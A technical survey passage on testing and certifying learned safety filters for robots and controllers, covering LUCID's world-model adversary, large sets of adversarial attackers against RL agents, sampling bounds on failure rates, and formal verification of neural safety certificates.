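### Turning the model's uncertainty into a disturbance set

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, published in October 2026 by two of the same researchers, adds an adversary. Its main example is a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The cameras can't show how slippery the spatula is, so the same movement may land the egg on the plate or flip it over. A world model trained on many such attempts predicts a range of outcomes. The method, LUCID, uses that range to define the disturbance set.

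The model's prediction is a probability distribution over the next latent state. LUCID's adversary replaces it with a worse distribution, within two limits:

1. **Distance from the prediction.** The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, must stay below a set limit.
2. **Familiarity.** The new distribution must rarely produce latent states that look unlike the training data. A separate network scores how unusual each state is.

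If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ, and the adversary moves the mean by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). For a given divergence, the adversary can therefore move the prediction further where the model predicts a wider range of outcomes.

If a model learns the system x′ = 2x + u + d from the first section using recordings in which d varied evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, its predicted next state has a standard deviation of 0.23. Moving the mean of this prediction by 0.4 gives a divergence of about 1.5, so a limit of 1.5 allows the full range of real disturbances.

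The researchers set both limits from held-out recordings. For the KL limit, they measure how far each actual outcome was from the model's prediction and keep the largest value in each run. In the car test below, they chose the limit so that a new run of the same kind should have a 99% probability of staying within it throughout.

Training then follows the pattern of ISAACS, with the world model as the simulator. Each run starts from a recorded image and ends early if it reaches an unfamiliar latent state. Unlike the ISAACS adversary, LUCID's adversary also receives the proposed control. Since the world model is a neural network, training can calculate how a small change to its prediction would affect the safety value instead of relying on trial and error. LUCID also keeps UNISafe's penalty for disagreement between networks.

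The paper proves that the exact robust value never overestimates safety if the real behaviour lies inside the disturbance set. The trained version only approximates that value. It enforces both limits through penalties, and the adversary can sometimes gain more by breaking a limit than it loses to the penalty. The adversary may also fail to find the worst outcome.

### Reversed steering, sliding blocks and a fried egg

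The first experiments used the simulated car again, with one of two disturbances. Either the steering could reverse at any step, or pushes could move the car at up to 0.3 m/s along each axis. The researchers compared LUCID with a filter that averages over outcomes and one that takes the worst of ten random predictions. They also changed LUCID's limits:

| Filter | Reversed steering: unsafe rated safe | Reversed steering: safe rated unsafe | Pushes: unsafe rated safe | Pushes: safe rated unsafe |
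|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Worst of ten | 2.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| LUCID, half the KL limit | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| LUCID, twice the KL limit | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| LUCID, no familiarity limit | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

The filter without an adversary missed a third of the unsafe states under pushes. LUCID missed far fewer. The worst-of-ten filter missed fewer still, but it rejected many more safe states than LUCID did. In 1,000 runs with pushes, the car failed 2.1% of the time with LUCID, 3.4% with the worst-of-ten filter and 21.8% with the average filter.

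The lower rows show that the results depend heavily on the limits. Halving the KL limit made the filter miss most of the previously missed unsafe states again, and doubling it made the filter reject most safe states under pushes.

Sampling worked less well in a harder simulated task, where an arm tilted one block so that a second slid onto a third. The researchers varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness without giving these values to the robot. They tested one task policy trained by reinforcement learning and another that imitated demonstrations, each in 2,000 runs:

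| Filter | Reinforcement learning: success | Reinforcement learning: failure | Imitation: success | Imitation: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Average outcome | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst sample | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| LUCID, no familiarity limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

The filter without an adversary hardly helped. Without the familiarity limit, the adversary could make blocks fall in physically impossible ways, and the robot never finished the task. It still had a safety failure in 43% of runs with the first policy, perhaps because a filter that predicts failure everywhere can't identify the safest action.

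The researchers also replayed 100 successful recordings under 20 different physical settings. LUCID reduced failures from 47% to 11%, but the success rate rose only from 33% to 34%. Most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs.

In the hardware test, a person controlled the arm for 900 recorded attempts to serve the egg. The researchers varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They then replayed 50 recordings, 30 of which had ended in failure, on each surface. They report that LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. On every surface, the robot failed less often with LUCID than with the average filter.

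The adversary can also help choose between actions. In another test, a task policy proposed eight short action sequences at a time, and the robot used the one with the best result under the adversary's predictions. The success rate rose from 35% to 70%, but each method had only 20 trials, so some of the gain may be luck.

### Errors outside the stated uncertainty

LUCID's adversary can expose some of the world model's own errors. When the researchers fixed all the physical properties of the blocks, the simulator had no disturbance left, but the first task policy still failed less often with LUCID (18%) than with the average filter (39%). The remaining uncertainty came from errors in the model and details the cameras couldn't show, and the predicted range of outcomes evidently covered part of it.

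Setting the limit from held-out data can also correct for a model that is overconfident in general. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the model's standard deviation is 0.115, half what it should be. A real disturbance of 0.4 then gives a divergence of about 6 instead of 1.5. If the held-out recordings contain such disturbances, the limit rises to about 6 and the adversary can use the full range again.

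This correction fails if the recordings leave out a condition. Suppose that d never exceeded 0.2 in them. The model's standard deviation is again 0.115, but now it matches the held-out data, so the limit stays at 1.5. The adversary can move the prediction by only 0.2, so x = 0.7 is again a false-safe state. An engineer with a hand-written simulator could enter a larger disturbance, even one that nobody had ever recorded.

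The familiarity limit makes such gaps harder to find because it keeps the adversary away from states unlike the training data. The researchers still need it, because without it the filter rejected 38% to 76% of safe states in the car tests. UNISafe's disagreement check covers part of the gap by treating unfamiliar steps as failures, but only if the networks disagree.

Neither method reliably catches encoder errors. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar maze as a familiar one, the networks' predictions may still agree, and the adversary searches for disturbances in the wrong maze. The LUCID paper acknowledges that its adversary "cannot recover outcomes that the [world model] has not learned to represent".

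The hardware results are good evidence that these filters help under conditions like those tested. They don't give a worst-case failure rate, because nobody searched for the most dangerous egg, surface or movement. The M&M's test was closer to a search for gaps in the learned model, since Nakamura and colleagues deliberately used bags that behaved differently from those in the recordings. A few trials with real bags exposed an error that an adversary confined to the Skittles model would probably have missed.

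## Six trained agents and 432 attackers: what a search without failures proves

A search can find no failures because the controller is safe or because the attacker is poor. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou measured how much the result depends on the attacker's training settings (*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, 2026). They trained six agents to move simulated robots, each with a different defence against false observations. They then attacked the agents with 432 versions of the same learned adversary.

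The adversary, PA-AD, is a network that picks a harmful action. A second step looks for a small change to the agent's observation that pushes the agent towards that action. No observed number may shift by more than a fixed limit. All 432 attackers had the same limit and the same goal. They came from every combination of these settings:

- six learning rates for the attacker's policy
- six learning rates for its critic
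- two kinds of network unit
- three sizes of bonus for randomness
- two limits on how far one update can change the policy

For each agent, the researchers listed the strongest 5% of attacker settings, about 22 of them, and found little overlap between the lists. An attacker tuned on one controller may therefore be weak against another, which would then look more robust than it is.

Andam and colleagues note that earlier studies often used only 30 or 50 attackers. Suppose 1% of settings produce an attacker that can make a given agent fail. A random draw of 30 settings would include none of these 74% of the time, while a draw of 432 would include none 1.3% of the time.

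### The worst attacker and the average one

For the full test, the researchers used 2,328 attackers per agent. These included PA-AD with three random seeds for each setting, and two other types. SA-RL outputs the false observation directly. RS first learns a critic and then uses it to choose false observations that lead to poor actions. These are the lowest scores on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot:

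| Defence | No attack | 432 RS attackers | 600 SA-RL attackers | 1,296 PA-AD attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Advis (the researchers' own) | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

The PA-AD group was the largest, but it didn't contain the strongest attacker for any of the six agents. PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD attackers, kept 81% of its normal score against the strongest SA-RL attacker, just under 65% against the strongest PA-AD attacker, and 28% against the strongest RS attacker. Trying more settings for one type of attack would not have made up for leaving out another type.

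The researchers report the minimum score because an average can hide complete failures. Suppose agent A scores 5,000 against 425 attackers and zero against the other seven, while agent B scores 4,000 against all 432. A has the higher average, 4,919, but its minimum is zero.

They also report the average over the worst few percent of attackers, known as the conditional value at risk. Over the worst 5%, A averages about 3,400 and B does better. Over the worst 10%, A averages about 4,200 and does better than B. The ranking also reversed on Walker2d, where Advis did better than SA-Reg over the worst 2% of attackers but worse over larger shares. The minimum is the right measure for a worst-case analysis, because a single successful attack within the limits is enough to show that an agent can fail. Adding attackers can only lower the minimum, whereas adding many weak ones raises the average over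 the worst 5%.

Even these minimums may be too optimistic for a safety analysis. The score for each attacker is an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarter of runs, so an attacker that ruins one run in five might not affect it. The researchers also used the full set of attackers to choose each defence's final settings, then reported scores against the same attackers. The scores are total rewards, so a low score may mean that the agent walked slowly, not that it fell.

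### Variation between training runs

The algorithm that trains the attacker can also reverse the result. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained SA-RL attackers with two common algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic. One defended Walker2d agent scored 4,323 undisturbed and 4,101 against the PPO attackers, but only 293 against the soft actor-critic attackers. For an undefended agent on a one-legged hopper, the PPO attackers were stronger, leaving it with a score of 871, compared with 2,828 against the soft actor-critic attackers. An engineer who had used only one of the two algorithms would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of these agents.

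Nakanishi and colleagues report the agent with the median result among several training runs, which hides how much the runs differ. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, averaged over at least ten seeds and disturbed the agents' actions instead of their observations. These are the results for a simulated four-legged robot that trained without disturbances:

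| Disturbance | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,548 | 815 |
| Random | 5,447 | 215 |
| Attack with an ordinary critic | 3,435 | 418 |
| Attack with a critic that expects further attacks | 719 | 529 |

If the standard error of 529 describes ten seeds, the agents' scores typically differ from their average by about 1,700. Some must have withstood the strongest attack far better than others, although all were trained the same way. A manufacturer that retrains its controller therefore can't rely on a search it ran on the previous version.

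The last two rows of the table also show how a flaw in an attacker's design can hide a weakness. An ordinary critic estimates the long-run score as if the attack ended after the current step, so an attacker that uses it picks the most harmful single disturbance. The stronger attacker's critic estimates the score under continued attack, so that attacker can prepare a failure over many steps.

### Why a search can come up empty

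A poor attacker is only one of several explanations for a search without failures:

| Explanation | Example from the earlier cases | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| No allowed disturbance causes a failure | The one-dimensional system at x = 0.5 | Nothing to expose; a proof could confirm it |
| The adversary trained badly | The ANYmal attack with the reversed reward | Other rewards, settings, seeds and types of attack |
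| The disturbance set leaves out the harmful disturbance | Sideways pushes allowed in only one direction | Wider limits and more channels |
| The search never tried the right starting state | The rare gap between two platforms | A search over starting states |
| The simulator can't produce the failure | The Skittles model and the bags of M&M's | Tests on hardware |

These cases can't be distinguished by the search result alone. When the second attack on the retrained ANYmal found nothing, for instance, any of these explanations could have been true. Andam and colleagues' large set of attackers makes bad training a less likely explanation, but neither that nor running the same attacker more often changes the likelihood of the explanations in the last three rows.

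### What failure-free runs prove

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, p is hard to reconcile with the result, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
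| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

For large n the bound is about 3/n. The quadruped that stayed safe in all 50 simulated runs could still fail as often as once in 17 runs. A single failure among the 50 would have raised the bound to 9.1%. Showing that a car crashes in fewer than one in a million runs takes about three million ordinary runs without a crash, which is why researchers use importance sampling.

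The runs have to be independent, and their starting states have to be drawn from the distribution the bound covers. If the controller, attacker and simulator are all deterministic, 50 runs from the same starting state are identical and count as one run.

The bound also applies only to the adversary in the test. In the earlier one-dimensional system x′ = 2x + u + d, the weak adversary only finds disturbances up to 0.2. If an engineer draws starting states uniformly from |x| ≤ 0.8 and uses the best control, no run against this adversary fails. After a million runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0003%. The full adversary, with disturbances up to 0.4, forces a failure from a quarter of those states. More runs against the weak adversary would lower the bound further without bringing it closer to the worst case.

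One could treat the attackers, rather than the runs, as the random sample. If someone drew 432 attackers at random from a range of settings and none of them caused a failure, then with 95% confidence at most 0.7% of attackers from that range would succeed. But a safe controller has to withstand all of them. The most damaging attacker may belong to that 0.7%, or may need a reward or a type of attack that the range doesn't include.

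### Correcting a learned safe set by sampling

Researchers use the same kind of calculation to check a safety value after training. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) presents such a check for DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation. The check works for any learned value that comes with a controller.

The learned value may be positive in states from which the controller fails. Lin and Bansal therefore look for a *correction level* δ, the highest learned value of any state from which the learned controller fails. If the engineer accepts only states with a learned value above δ, the controller is safe from every one of them. Finding δ exactly would mean checking infinitely many states, so they estimate it by sampling:

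1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above the current δ. In the first round, draw from all states.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each state.
3. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the states that failed, and go back to step 1 with new states.
4. Stop when a round contains no failures.

In their experiments this took three or four rounds. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and β, and requires

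N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + 1)

If the procedure stops, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the states in the corrected safe set are unsafe. β is the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. It can be tiny, because the number of sampled states N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, each round needs 75,683 states.

The main high-dimensional example has nine dimensions: two position coordinates and a heading for each of three cars. The cars drive at constant speed, and one controller steers all three to keep them apart. The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Lin and Bansal then tested a million states from the remainder, and five led to a collision, far fewer than the guarantee allows.

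A single level for all states can be wasteful, because one badly learned region shrinks the safe set everywhere. The same researchers therefore allowed some failures in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). If k of N sampled runs fail, the bound on the unsafe share follows from the sum that Hu later used to certify the car facing a pedestrian or a Segway rider. When k = 0, this reduces to the formula for failure-free runs, with β in place of 0.05.

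For the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs started from one candidate set failed. This gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of that set is safe. In another comparison, lowering the share guaranteed to be safe from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified set by 45%.

The 2022 method belongs to *scenario optimization*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample of them. Lin and Bansal also derived the 2023 bound from *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to bound any predictor's error rate. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent here.

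Later work reuses the correction. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts δ from the learned value, which moves the edge of the safe set but keeps the slopes that a safety filter uses to choose actions. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) applies conformal prediction to safety values from reinforcement learning and tests several independently trained value networks as a joint filter.

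*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter while the system runs. It compares the learned value before and after each step and changes the threshold for intervening according to the difference. Its guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned value rates as unsafe, but the learned value may be wrong, so the guarantee doesn't limit failures.

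In all the sampling methods, ε is a share of randomly drawn states, but a robot doesn't visit states at random. A task policy that favours speed, like the race car's, may keep returning to the edge of the safe set. If the unsafe 0.1% lies along that edge, the robot can reach it far more often than once in a thousand runs.

### Sampling with a disturbance

Both of Lin and Bansal's papers omit disturbances from the equations of motion and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. This gap is substantial because, without a disturbance, only the controller can be weak, so the check can only err on the cautious side.

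If the system has a disturbance, the engineer has to choose a disturbance policy for the simulated runs. A run without a failure proves only that this policy didn't cause one. The formulas still hold, but "unsafe" now means "unsafe against the chosen policy". Against the weak adversary in the one-dimensional system, the sampling procedure would certify |x| ≤ 0.8 for any ε, however small.

One obvious attacker applies the disturbance that lowers the learned value fastest, as Teoh and colleagues do when training MADR. But *ConDR* (2026) points out that MADR's training targets come from the model itself, not from known correct answers. This attacker would therefore probably miss the same dangers as the learned value, and the check would pass despite them.

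A stronger test would simulate every sampled state against many separately trained attackers, like those of Andam and colleagues, and count the state as a failure if any of them succeeds. The test would still cover only those attackers, but it would be much harder to pass by luck.

### Checking every state

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof about all states in a region. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, verify a learned value V for one fixed backup controller. With the signs used here, the proof has to establish two conditions:

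- Wherever V is zero or more, the safety margin is also zero or more.
- Wherever V is zero or more, it is still zero or more after the next step.

Together they keep the system safe forever, whereas Lin and Bansal's runs cover a fixed length of time.

Each unit in the networks outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs. For any fixed combination of units that output zero, the whole network is linear, and an optimization program can check the conditions exactly. But a network with two layers of 64 units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The program can rule out large groups of them at once, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

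Because the proof takes so much computation, earlier training methods first search for violations with an adversary and start the verifier only when the search finds none. According to Clement and colleagues, the verifier then often finds a violation that the adversary missed, so training resumes and the cycle repeats. The adversary follows gradients from individual states, so it can miss violations elsewhere, especially in high dimensions.

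Their own method uses randomized decision trees to map the regions where the conditions fail, and trains the value on states from all of them. The verifier still makes the final decision. On four benchmark systems and a car that avoids obstacles, the method shortened the time to a proof and generally enlarged the certified region. They also ran the filter on a small real racing car on a new track, without a safety violation.

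The amount of computation verification needs depends on the size of the networks as well as the dimension of the state, so verification has no simple limit like the grid's six dimensions. The racing car is still much easier to verify than a 36-dimensional walking robot, because the car's backup controller is a simple linear rule with limits on its output. The proof is about a neural network that imitates the car's motion, and it applies to the real car only if the two agree throughout the certified region.

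Clement and colleagues' equations contain no disturbance either. In principle, a verifier can include one without training an adversary, by treating d as another input and checking the second condition for every allowed value. In the one-dimensional system, let the controller be u = −2x, capped at full force. The set |x| ≤ 0.6 passes because the next state stays within 0.6 for every d up to 0.4, but the set |x| ≤ 0.8 fails because x = 0.8 and d = 0.4 lead to 1.0. This counterexample shows that the larger set isn't safe under that controller, even though a million runs against the weak adversary had found nothing wrong with it.
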